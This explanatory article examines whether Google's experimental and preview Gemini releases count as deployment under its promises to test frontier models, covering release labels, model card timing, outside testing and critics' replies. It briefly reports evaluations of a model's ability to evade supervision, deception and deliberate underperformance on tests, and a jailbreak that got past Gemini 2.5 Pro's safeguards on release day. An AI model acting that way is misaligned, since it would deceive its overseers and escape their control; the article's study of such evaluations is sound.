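# Do preview and experimental AI releases count as deployment? Google's Gemini models and the promise to test before release

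## What experimental, preview and general availability mean

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Google often lets people use a new Gemini model weeks or months before declaring it finished, and labels it "experimental" or "preview" until then. Google has joined other AI companies in promising to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before deploying them. If anyone can already use a model that Google calls experimental, does the promise require Google to have finished the tests by now, or only before it removes the label?

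In 2025, Google published no safety report with Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave the model's experimental label as the reason. Whether a preview or experimental release counts as deployment depends partly on what the labels mean, and Google defines them in its documentation for programmers and business customers.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The promises apply specifically to such models because a new one may have abilities that nobody has examined yet, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model card is a short public document on a model's uses, limits and safety results; some companies call it a system card. Google also publishes technical reports, which are longer and cover a whole family of Gemini models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is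 a government body that tests frontier models.

### Google's release stages

Consumers use Gemini models in the Gemini app. Programmers use the Gemini API, which lets their software send requests to a model on Google's servers, or they try models in a web tool called Google AI Studio. Businesses can also use Google Cloud, whose AI service, formerly Vertex AI, is now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The API and Google Cloud have separate rules, which causes some of the confusion about what a preview is.

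Google makes the fewest commitments at the experimental stage. In its current guide to the API's models, Google says it releases experimental models to gather feedback and get its latest work to developers quickly. It warns that they are typically unsuitable for production use, meaning use in a product that customers depend on, and that access to them may change. Around March 2025, Google said that experimental models were open to all users, that it could swap one for another without notice, and that it did not guarantee any of them would become stable. Several led only to other experimental models. For example, Google replaced gemini-exp-1114 with gemini-exp-1206, and then with an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro. Access also varied under the experimental label. Anyone could use Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, but Google offered its image and speech features only to users on an allowlist.

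Experimental access can be free. When Google announced a paid preview in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*, it kept the experimental version of the model free, with lower rate limits (caps on how much a customer may send in a given time). Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google uses prompts and responses from its unpaid services to improve its products, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By the autumn of 2026, Google had nearly stopped using the experimental label. Only Lyria RealTime, a music generator, still had the experimental suffix in Google's list of API models.

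A preview involves more commitment from both Google and developers than an experimental release does. Google typically charges for it, allows developers to use it in production, and gives at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing it. Its rate limits may be tighter than a stable model's, though they can still be generous. For batch processing, where a customer queues a large job and collects the results later, Google's published quotas are the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending, up to a billion tokens (fragments of words) in the queue at once.

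Google has not always given the two weeks' notice. According to its API changelog, the company launched Gemini 3 Pro Preview on November 18, 2025, announced on February 26, 2026 that it would shut the model down, and did so eleven days later, on March 9. A developer complained about the short notice in a thread on Google's forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*.

The permission to use previews in production is fairly new. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred production use of anything marked "Preview", and in early 2025 Google applied the same ban to experimental models. The 2026 terms have no such clause.

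Google Cloud's terms still restrict how customers may use previews. Google says Cloud previews are ready for customers to test but may lack features, and that they come with no commitment to technical support and no service-level agreement (a contractual guarantee such as a minimum uptime). The average Cloud preview lasts about six months. Under Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may use a preview only for evaluation and testing unless Google agrees otherwise in writing, and they may not pass its output to third parties. But Google exempts some models from these restrictions on the Agent Platform, including Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A business could therefore build a commercial service on any of Google's main Gemini 3 previews.

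The last stage is general availability (GA), which Google calls "stable" in the API. Google says that stable models usually don't change and recommends them for most production software. On Google Cloud, GA products are open to all customers and covered by any applicable service-level agreement. They are also covered by Google Cloud's deprecation policy, which excludes products at earlier stages. When Gemini 2.5 Pro became stable on June 17, 2025, Google listed its retirement date as June 17, 2026.

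A stable model can last less than a year. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on October 13, 2026 and deprecated it on December 1. From December 15, the API will send all requests for Argon to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to the copy of Google's changelog in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Argon will have lasted nine weeks in the API as a stable model, less time than Gemini 3 Pro's almost sixteen weeks as a preview.

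Developers can also use a preview without choosing one. Google maintains aliases such as gemini-pro-latest, which point to the newest model of a given kind, whatever its release stage. On January 21, 2026, Google switched that alias to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. From then on, software that used the alias ran on a preview, and the people using that software may never have seen the model labeled as one.

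### Whether the labels say anything about safety

Google doesn't mention testing a model for dangerous capabilities in any of these definitions. The word "testing" refers to customers trying out the product. A Cloud customer who uses a preview for "evaluation and testing purposes" is checking whether the software meets the customer's own needs. The documentation doesn't support reading "preview" as "Google hasn't finished the safety tests" or "generally available" as "the model passed". A preview may have gone through every test Google runs, but an outsider can't tell from the label whether it has.

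Google's terms address safety elsewhere, without reference to the release stage. The 2026 API terms make developers responsible for choosing suitable safety settings and have them acknowledge that Google has not tested its robotics models with every make of robot. Google also treats some models as needing closer monitoring. The *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* class Gemini 4 Neon as a "Google Frontier Model" and refer customers to Google's rules on abuse monitoring. The entry for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which reached general availability six days earlier, has no such classification, so the release stage does not explain the difference.

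Google can also publish safety information while a model is in preview. When it released Gemini Omni Flash, a video model, as a public preview on June 30, 2026, the changelog entry linked to a model card.

A label can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2025 Google relabelled the Gemini 2.5 models in the Gemini app from "experimental" to "preview" and said that only the names had changed (9to5Google, 2025). Some weeks later it released an upgraded preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the app and the API, and announced that this model would become the stable version in a couple of weeks. For anyone worried about misuse, that announcement matters more than the label, because the preview could already help a malicious user as much as the stable version would.

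### Four events and three duties

In ordinary speech, "release" can mean several events. Google finishes training a model, and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stop changing. It may then give selected outsiders access. In July 2026 it was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners before launch, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). At some point Google opens the model to the public, and it may also declare the model generally available.

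People most often treat public opening and general availability as the same thing, but at Google the two can be months apart. Gemini 3 Pro was open to the public for almost four months, and Google shut it down without listing a stable version in its changelog. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, entered preview in February 2026 and was still in preview in mid-November. Gemini 4 Argon had no such gap, since Google's first changelog entry for the model announces general availability. Google also describes a version of Argon for defensive cybersecurity as generally available, but it isn't open to the public, and only customers on the allowlist of Google's Fairwind Program can use it. That seems inconsistent with Google Cloud's definition of general availability as open to all customers.

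A promise to test "before general availability" would therefore never have required Google to test Gemini 3 Pro, however many people used it. For Argon, it would make no difference whether the promise referred to first release or general availability. The argument over previews concerns models like Gemini 3 Pro, and each update can raise it again, because an upgraded preview has new weights that the earlier tests did not cover.

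The companies' promises also include several duties that could apply at different times. One is to test the model, which the developer can do before anyone outside has access. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the developer has little reason to wait until people who might misuse the model can use it.

Testing by outsiders is harder to classify as before or after deployment, because outside testers need access to the model. If a company deploys a model as soon as anyone beyond its staff can use it, the UK AISI could never test a model before deployment, because giving it access would count as deployment. A workable definition has to make an exception for evaluators or place deployment later than first outside access. Either choice raises the question of whether access for partners and invited customers counts as deployment, since they often get access at about the same time as evaluators but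 are there to use the model rather than look for dangers in it.

Publishing test results is a separate duty from running the tests. A company could finish its tests before opening a preview and still need time to write the report, which is the most natural reason to let the report wait for the stable version. But until a report is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the report is late or the tests were never run. This is why the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro began with publication. A promise that covers both testing and reporting may need two dates, since a company can miss one without missing the other.

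Legislators have chosen their own triggers for legal duties. In EU law, the trigger is the first time a company makes a model available in the Union as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. California requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

The order of testing and release matters partly because Google can't fully undo a release. Gemini models run on its servers, so it can withdraw one, unlike a developer whose models people download and run themselves. It also logs paid customers' prompts and the models' answers for a limited time to catch violations of its usage policy. But withdrawing a model only stops further use. If the model has already helped someone find a flaw in a hospital's software or get past a difficult step in growing a pathogen, that person still has the answer. Tests that Google finishes six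 weeks into a preview can therefore protect people from what the model does after that, but not from help it has already given.

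## When Gemini previews were tested and documented

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025 and declared it stable 84 days later, on June 17. Between those dates, it published its safety findings in installments and replaced the model twice. For later models, Google has generally published a model card on the day the preview opened. Since May 2026, it has launched most of its main Gemini models as generally available, with no public preview.

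### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to June 2025

Google named the March version gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25 in the API and described it in the changelog as a public experimental model. Within days Google had also rolled it out to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. It was clearly a frontier model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports a score of 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, against 8.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3, which came out three weeks later, scored 20.3%.

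On April 2, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that a safety report was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). A day later, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the model was labeled experimental.

Google's paid preview followed on April 4, the date of the changelog entry for "a public preview Gemini 2.5 Pro version with billing enabled". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, dates the preview to April 16, the day Google published its first model card for 2.5 Pro. That date would mean that only the experimental release went without a card, but according to the changelog, customers could pay for the preview for twelve days before Google published one.

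The experimental release and the first preview were also the same model. Both API names end in 03-25. In May, Google changed the model's name on its card from "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)".

The April 16 card came 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages, and TIME counted eight. Google told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, when it made the family's final version fully available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, noticed that the card lacked results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. He suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them and decided to hold the results until the full release.

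On April 28, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that covered specific evaluations. Google also mentioned "third party external testers" in it for the first time, without naming them.

On May 6 Google released a second preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and pointed the first preview's name at it, so software requesting the March model received the May one. Google revised the model card three days later to cover both. It released a third preview on June 5. *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025) announced general availability on June 17 and reported no changes from the June 5 preview. The public had therefore been using the stable model for twelve days before general availability. Google's list of model cards gives June 27, ten days after general availability, as the date of the latest update to the 2.5 Pro card.

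### What Google and outsiders had tested before release

Google's main statement about timing came from a spokesperson, who told Fortune that the model had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before its release. Google explains both terms in the model card. Development evaluations are automated and human checks that Google runs during and after training to follow the model's progress. Assurance evaluations are run by people outside the model's development team, who keep their test prompts from the developers so that nobody can tune the model to pass. The results go to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which decides on release. The results Google published from these evaluations mainly cover how often a model breaks its content policies on child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, among other things.

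Google tests for dangerous capabilities under a separate procedure, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it introduced in May 2024 and revised in February 2025. For each area of risk, Google defines one or more critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. It sets an alert threshold well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay under the critical level.

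Google tests at regular intervals and when a model's abilities improve exceptionally, so it does not need to run every test on every model before release. It applied this reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in the model card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach the critical levels. Google also reported tests of 2.5 Pro itself but did not say when it had run them.

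Google may well have finished those tests before March 25. Its head of product said in early April that it had already run safety tests, and the spokesperson's statement may cover more than the two kinds it mentioned, because it used the word "including". But these are the company's own claims, and neither refers specifically to dangerous capabilities. The documents do establish that Google had results by April 28. It almost certainly produced some of the published figures after the release, because in May it replaced the March model's scores on deception with results from newer versions of the tests.

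The record on outside testing is clearer, although it took five months to emerge. Google had given the UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. In April 2025, it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the institute or its American counterpart had evaluated 2.5 Pro. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes an August letter in which 60 lawmakers made that accusation. The same month, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AISI only after releasing it on March 25. TIME did not report how long after the release the institute got access.

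Google named three other outside testers to TIME: Apollo Research, which examines models for deceptive behavior, and the firms Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME gives no date for their access, so any of them could have started before or after the release.

The card includes none of the external testers' findings. In the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google writes that it evaluates models both internally and through third parties but reports only the internal results. Google had experts judge the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but left the equivalent work on chemical weapons to its external testers. For chemistry, the card therefore includes multiple-choice scores but no expert judgment.

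### What the tests found

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of its critical capability levels. The model came closest to the cybersecurity level called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches this level if it can help attackers carry out high-impact cyberattacks at a tenth or less of what they would cost with the AI tools of 2024.

To measure this, Google used an outside vendor's challenges, which cover four skills an attacker needs: gathering information about a target, building tools, using existing tools and staying hidden. The March version solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, where "hard" means the level of an experienced security professional. Google judged that the model had crossed the alert threshold but not reached the critical level. It thought revisions in the next few months might produce a model that did reach that level, and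 it promised more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. This was the card's most important finding for people outside Google, and Google published it no earlier than April 28, almost five weeks after the model became public.

A second set of tests measured whether the model could carry out an attack on its own. In each test, it had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google built the broader benchmark because it thinks a model that fails the hard tasks can't fully automate an attack but might still give a human attacker useful help.

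In biology and related fields, experts found that 2.5 Pro gave more detailed and accurate answers than earlier models to the same prompts, and that some answers were potentially actionable. They also found that it did not consistently get a user through the hardest stages of making a weapon. Users could already get much of what it offered from Gemini 2.0 by asking a few more questions.

The results on AI research are harder to interpret. Google used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours, but left out two because they need internet access. In May it corrected the average score to 0.73, where 1 is a good human solution, but kept the statement that the model achieves roughly 10–30% of expert performance. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and the statement may be left over from the earlier calculation. Google had no dedicated test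 for a related level, whether a model could substantially speed up AI progress, and answered "likely no".

Google also tested whether the model could undermine human control if it tried to. The model would need to understand its own situation as software under supervision and be able to act against its instructions without the supervisor noticing. The March version solved 2 of 11 challenges on the first ability and 2 of 5 on the second.

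Nearly all of these results are for the March version. Google repeated part of the cybersecurity testing on the May version because the March version had crossed an alert threshold in that area. The scores were similar, at 5 of 8, 13 of 28 and 4 of 12. In the other three areas, Google ran no new tests and inferred from the March results that the May version was unlikely to reach a critical level. It reran its automated content-safety tests on the May version but limited the assurance evaluation to child safety.

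The framework is meant to work this way, and the inference is reasonable for two versions released six weeks apart, but it is weaker evidence than a test. The version that Google declared stable in June was newer than both versions in the May card.

### The releases since then

The table gives dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the main language models that followed. Most come from Google's changelog, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* for late 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list whose newest entry is from November 5, 2026. A dash means that these records and Google's statements about testing give no date or detail, though a document or test may still exist.

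| Model | Label at public launch | First public access | Model card | Frontier safety results | General availability | Outside testing that Google reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | April 28, 2025, in the fuller card | June 17, 2025 | UK AISI, after release; three firms, timing unstated |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Preview | November 18, 2025 | Same day | November 2025 | Never; shut down March 9, 2026 | UK AISI, early access; the same three firms |
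| Gemini 3 Flash | Preview | December 17, 2025 | Same day | — | None by September 3, 2026 | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview | February 19, 2026 | Same day | — | None by mid-November 2026 | — |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Preview | March 3, 2026 | Same day | — | May 7, 2026 | — |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GA | May 19, 2026 | Same day | — | May 19, 2026 | — |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GA | July 21, 2026 | Same day | — | July 21, 2026 | — |
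| Gemini 4 Argon | GA | October 13, 2026 | Same day | October 2026 | October 13, 2026 | Independent testers, in the safety report |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | GA, after restricted access from October 28 | November 10, 2026 | Not on the list of early November | — | November 10, 2026 | US government's voluntary pre-release process |
| Gemini 4 Neon | GA | November 18, 2026 | — | — | November 18, 2026 | — |

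Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives one date per card, either when it was published or when it was last updated. If that date is the day a preview opened, Google must have had the card ready by then and not revised it since. The dates match for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the three-week wait for a Gemini 2.5 Pro card did not recur with these models.

Google also changed what it published. In the opening paragraph of the 2.5 Pro card, Google deferred the detailed technical report until after general availability. It dropped that statement from the opening of its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and wrote instead that the card contains more information than earlier ones. Google published the dangerous-capability results separately in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report gives only the month, November, as its date, so it appeared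 at most twelve days after the preview. By then Google had revised the framework again and added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

Google no longer seems to publish new documentation just because a model becomes generally available. It moved Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from preview to general availability after 65 days without updating its model card. It did the same with Gemini 3 Pro Image, an image generator that spent more than six months in preview. Gemini Omni Flash, the video model, is an exception. Google updated that model's card on the day of general availability, and also released a new version with more capabilities that day.

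Then Google largely stopped using public previews for its main models. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash as generally available on May 19, 2026, without a preview, and did the same with 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between July and September. Each has a card from its launch day. Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google was testing with partners in July, is not in the card list. Google still uses the preview label for more specialized products, such as its robotics models.

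With Gemini 4, Google instead began announcing models before opening them. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced Argon on September 30 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*), and Google opened it to everyone thirteen days later. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the day it opened, described Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Google's long *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that month, covers dangerous capabilities, monitoring after launch, access for trusted users, and whether the model can recognize a test and deliberately do badly in it. Developers choosing a model that October had far more to read on the first day than those who tried Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

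Gemini 4 Carbon also took thirteen days to go from announcement to general release, but on October 28 Google gave early access to selected cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind Program, and only to them. Google said it would release the model broadly after gathering feedback and working on the model's guardrails, as Franzen reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026). The general release followed on November 10.

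Carbon's documentation is less complete than Argon's. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google published some results with the announcement, including cybersecurity benchmark scores of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and 54.8% on ExploitGym with the guardrails off. But when Google added another model's card to its list on November 5, the list had no card for Carbon, which the defenders had been able to use for eight days. Google may have published a Carbon card elsewhere or added one by the general release.

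### Whether outside testing comes first

Google's statements about outside testing have become more specific since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they rarely include dates. When it launched Gemini 3, Google said it had given the UK AISI early access. If "early" means before the November 18 launch, the institute got access before release, rather than after it as with 2.5 Pro. Google did not say how long the institute had or whether it tested the version released to the public.

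In December 2025, while announcing an expanded partnership with the institute, Google DeepMind (2025) again named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers, this time of models including Gemini 3. The company did not name its external testers in the Gemini 3 safety documents, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized on his blog, thezvi. He argued that named testers could at least confirm Google's basic account at release, even if their full reports needed more time. Confirmation on launch day would also show that the testers had the model before then.

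Google's safety report for Argon has a section on independent external safety testing and also covers it in the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For 2.5 Pro, by contrast, Google wrote that it was reporting only internal results. According to TrustList, Google said when it announced Carbon that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. If the government finished its tests by November 10, they came before public access, but they may still have come after the first defenders began using the model, since Google announced the testing and the defenders' access on the same day.

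Some outsiders evidently do get models early for other purposes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares the performance of AI models, had a score for Carbon on the day of the announcement, although the model had no public API. Google can therefore arrange a few days or weeks of access before launch, at least for performance tests. Safety testers may need longer, particularly if they have to build new tests or look for ways around the guardrails.

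In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash-Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organizations. The testers keep their questions inside a cryptographic "box" so that Google cannot use them to improve later models' scores. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it doesn't affect whether testers get a model before the public does.

### Models that never left preview

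Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually became stable, so Google's promise of a fuller report at that point came due on a specific date in practice. Gemini 3 Pro never became stable, and by mid-November 2026 its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had been in preview more than three times as long as 2.5 Pro took to go from first release to stable version. As of early September, the changelog listed no general availability release for Gemini 3 Flash, although Google had by then released four newer Flash models as stable.

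These previews were Google's leading products in their time. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. If Google had still saved its detailed reports for general availability, as it did in spring 2025, it would not have published one for either Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro.

This had already happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released in February 2025 under the experimental label and never made stable. Later that year, Google scheduled its shutdown for December. The list of model cards has no card for it, only a footnote in which Google DeepMind explains that it released the model "as an experimental model only". Google had tested 2.0 Pro for dangerous capabilities, and in spring 2025 it published some of the scores for comparison in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card.

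## Google's argument about experimental releases, and the replies

Google says Gemini 2.0 Pro has no model card because the model is labeled experimental, and it gave the same explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025. Its critics replied to a stronger claim, that a company hasn't deployed a model as long as it calls the model experimental. Google did not make that claim in any statement that journalists reported during the dispute. Without it, Google's argument lacks a reason why experimental models don't need cards, and whether the critics' replies succeed depends partly on which reason one supplies.

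### What Google has said

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained to TechCrunch on April 3, nine days after the release, why Google had published no model card. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google had not done so "because it considers the model to be an 'experimental' release". The wording seems to be the reporter's, except for the word "experimental".

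According to TIME, Doshi also said that Google uses experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before its production launch. At launch, Google would publish a model card describing safety tests it had already run. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, similarly writes that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

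In mid-April, a Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged on its commitments, and repeated that a fuller report would follow the final version. Google seems to have kept to that plan. Nolan says the longer report came out in late June, months after the release of the full version, but that is correct only if the full version came out in March. If the full version is dated to general availability on June 17, the report followed in less than two weeks.

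In August, Google DeepMind told both TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" as part of development, including checks by the UK AISI. But Google also told TIME that the institute received the model only after its release, so "development" must include weeks when the public was already using the model. This is the closest Google came to saying that the March release came before deployment.

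### A reconstruction of the argument

Google's statements mostly explain why documents were missing. To answer the charge of a broken promise, it would need an argument like this:

1. An experimental release serves to gather feedback.
2. The model is still changing, so a full report would soon be out of date.
3. The promises to test and report apply to the finished product.
4. Google's internal testing already protects people who use the model before then.

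Doshi said that the release was for feedback and that Google had already run safety tests. Google planned to improve the model before its production launch, which implies that the model was still changing. But in the reported exchanges, Google hasn't said that its promises apply only to a finished product, and without that premise, it doesn't follow that the promises did not yet apply.

### Releasing a model to collect feedback

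Some faults appear only when many people use a model, because a testing team can't anticipate everything that millions of users will ask. If the company finds a fault while customers still regard the model as provisional, it can fix it before they depend on the model. Early access can therefore make the eventual product safer.

Feedback had already changed how Google made experimental releases. When 2.5 Pro came out, Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind announced that it would be the first experimental model with billing and higher rate limits. This was developers' second most common request about experimental launches, after shorter model names. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the announcement in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, on his blog thezvi. The change also weakens Google's argument, because it made experimental releases less limited.

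Doshi's description of the release as limited was partly true on March 25, when Google offered the model in AI Studio and, in the Gemini app, only to paying subscribers. Days later Google gave the model to all free users, saying in a post quoted by TIME that it wanted to get its most intelligent model to more people as soon as possible. That reason applies whether or not anyone sends feedback. Companies also collect feedback on finished products, so collecting it doesn't distinguish an experiment from a deployment.

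Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME that companies have a responsibility to test new technology themselves. He compared Google to a carmaker that asks drivers to report when the brakes fail. The comparison would be fair if Google had relied on its users to discover serious dangers, but it is less fair if Google had already finished its main safety tests, as it says it had. In that case, Croft's objection applies mainly to faults that only wide use can reveal, and a stable release would expose people to those too.

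A company can also collect feedback from a smaller group. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google at first released Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group. The need for feedback can justify giving some people early access, but it doesn't explain why everyone needed access to 2.5 Pro before Google published anything about its safety.

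### Documenting a model that is still changing

Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice before general availability, so a long report on the March version would soon have described a model that most developers were no longer using. Requiring evaluators to publish on launch day may also lead them to rush their tests, or to spend time documenting a version that will last six weeks when they could be studying a more dangerous one.

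But the March version didn't change in the 22 days before Google published a card, so the prospect of later versions can't explain why Google could write a card for this version in mid-April but not in March.

The March results also remained useful after the model changed. Google relied on them for three of its four areas of dangerous capability when it judged the May version. If they were good enough for that, they were worth publishing while people were still using the March version.

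Google could concede that it owed users a short card at launch and still defend delaying the long technical report. This division is reasonable because a card can give the main results for the version people are using, and the report can cover the methods and the whole family of models later. Google has come close to this arrangement since Gemini 3 Pro.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised a different problem with Google's plan to report "once per model family". Kahn and Nolan reported that he worried Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which are models trained further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity. Such a version can behave very differently from the model it came from. Anyone who would delay a report because a model is still changing therefore also has a reason to write another when a later version differs enough.

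### Whether the promises apply only to the finished product

In software, deploying a program often means putting it into production, where customers rely on it. Google's terms barred production use of experimental models in early 2025, so by that definition Google could say it had shown the model to the public without deploying it. General availability is also easy to date, because Google announces it. If every early release triggered every duty, a company might keep its models internal for longer, and outsiders would learn later what those models could do.

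The main problem is that Google chooses the label, and so decides when its promise takes effect. If the promise takes effect only when Google calls a model generally available, it would never have taken effect for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz acknowledged the experimental label but called 2.5 Pro "a rather widespread release". He thought Google was reluctant to share information about any of its products and blamed the missing documentation on "operational incompetence", but he didn't accuse the company of hiding anything.

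That April, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models scored higher on many benchmarks. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1's risks had crossed that level. A company can thus avoid publishing a report by claiming either that it hasn't deployed a model or that the model isn't a frontier model. Bankston described Google's thin documentation as part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

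Safety reports also came late when there was no dispute over whether a release was experimental. OpenAI published the safety report for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, 22 days after launch, according to TIME. Google's first card for 2.5 Pro took the same time. Google could argue that delays of a few weeks were common in the industry in early 2025. That would make its conduct less unusual, but it would not support the claim that the promises applied only once a product was finished.

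Google could have stated this interpretation in advance. A company that plans to publish its results two months after first public access can say so when it makes the promise, and governments can then decide whether to accept the delay. For 2.5 Pro, Google explained the role of the experimental label only after the model was public and reporters had asked about the missing model card.

### Whether Google's own tests were enough

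Companies test models before release so that they can hold back any that are too dangerous. Once a company has run the tests and made a sound decision, publishing the results doesn't make the model safer for people already using it. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). The results it published for 2.5 Pro in late April showed that no model had reached a critical capability level. If Google had obtained those results before March 25, its users were as safe in March as they were in May.

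Google says it finished its own tests before it released the model on March 25. If so, it assessed the model before deployment even if that release counts as deployment, and it doesn't need the experimental label to defend those tests. The label could excuse only the late report and the UK AISI's late access to the model.

But nobody outside Google could check. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Thomas Woodside, who used figures from Anthropic to explain why this mattered. Anthropic had found that its model improved people's performance on a biology test 2.1-fold, and it treated anything below 2.8-fold as acceptable. Woodside reasoned that if Google used a similar limit, its stronger new model might already exceed it, though he didn't claim that it did. Peter Wildeford, also quoted in the post, thought the lack of information was a bad norm but not yet dangerous. Mowshowitz replied that he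 couldn't tell whether it was dangerous, and that this was the problem.

Google's later results were reassuring on this point, but until it published them, Woodside's question had no public answer.

Users also had some evidence that the model's safeguards were weak. A well-known jailbreaker, someone who looks for prompts that make a model ignore its rules, got past them on the day of release. According to thezvi, an old prompt worked immediately. This meant that public safety depended heavily on the limits of the model's abilities, which the unpublished tests measured. It did not prove that the model was dangerous, since a model that can't help with a serious attack still can't after a jailbreak.

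Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, considered transparency part of responsible research, whatever the tests found. She told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and check its safety afterwards, yet AI companies release their products and then investigate the problems. She blamed the pressure to be first and best. Her comparison, like Croft's, depends on the safety work having come after the release, and the public record doesn't show that this was true of Google's internal tests. The comparison fits the UK AISI's testing better, because the institute got the model only after the public did.

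Bankston told Nolan and Kahn that if companies can't keep even basic voluntary promises, they are releasing models too quickly, and legislators should write transparency rules that the companies can't avoid. Such rules would directly address the problem of trust, but legislators would have to decide when they apply, a question that the dispute over 2.5 Pro had left open.

### The lawmakers' letter

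Among the critics, British politicians addressed the meaning of deployment most directly. On August 29, 2025, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TIME and Fortune reported 60 signatories, while the page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63. They include members of both houses of the UK Parliament and of the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights, both signed. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign.

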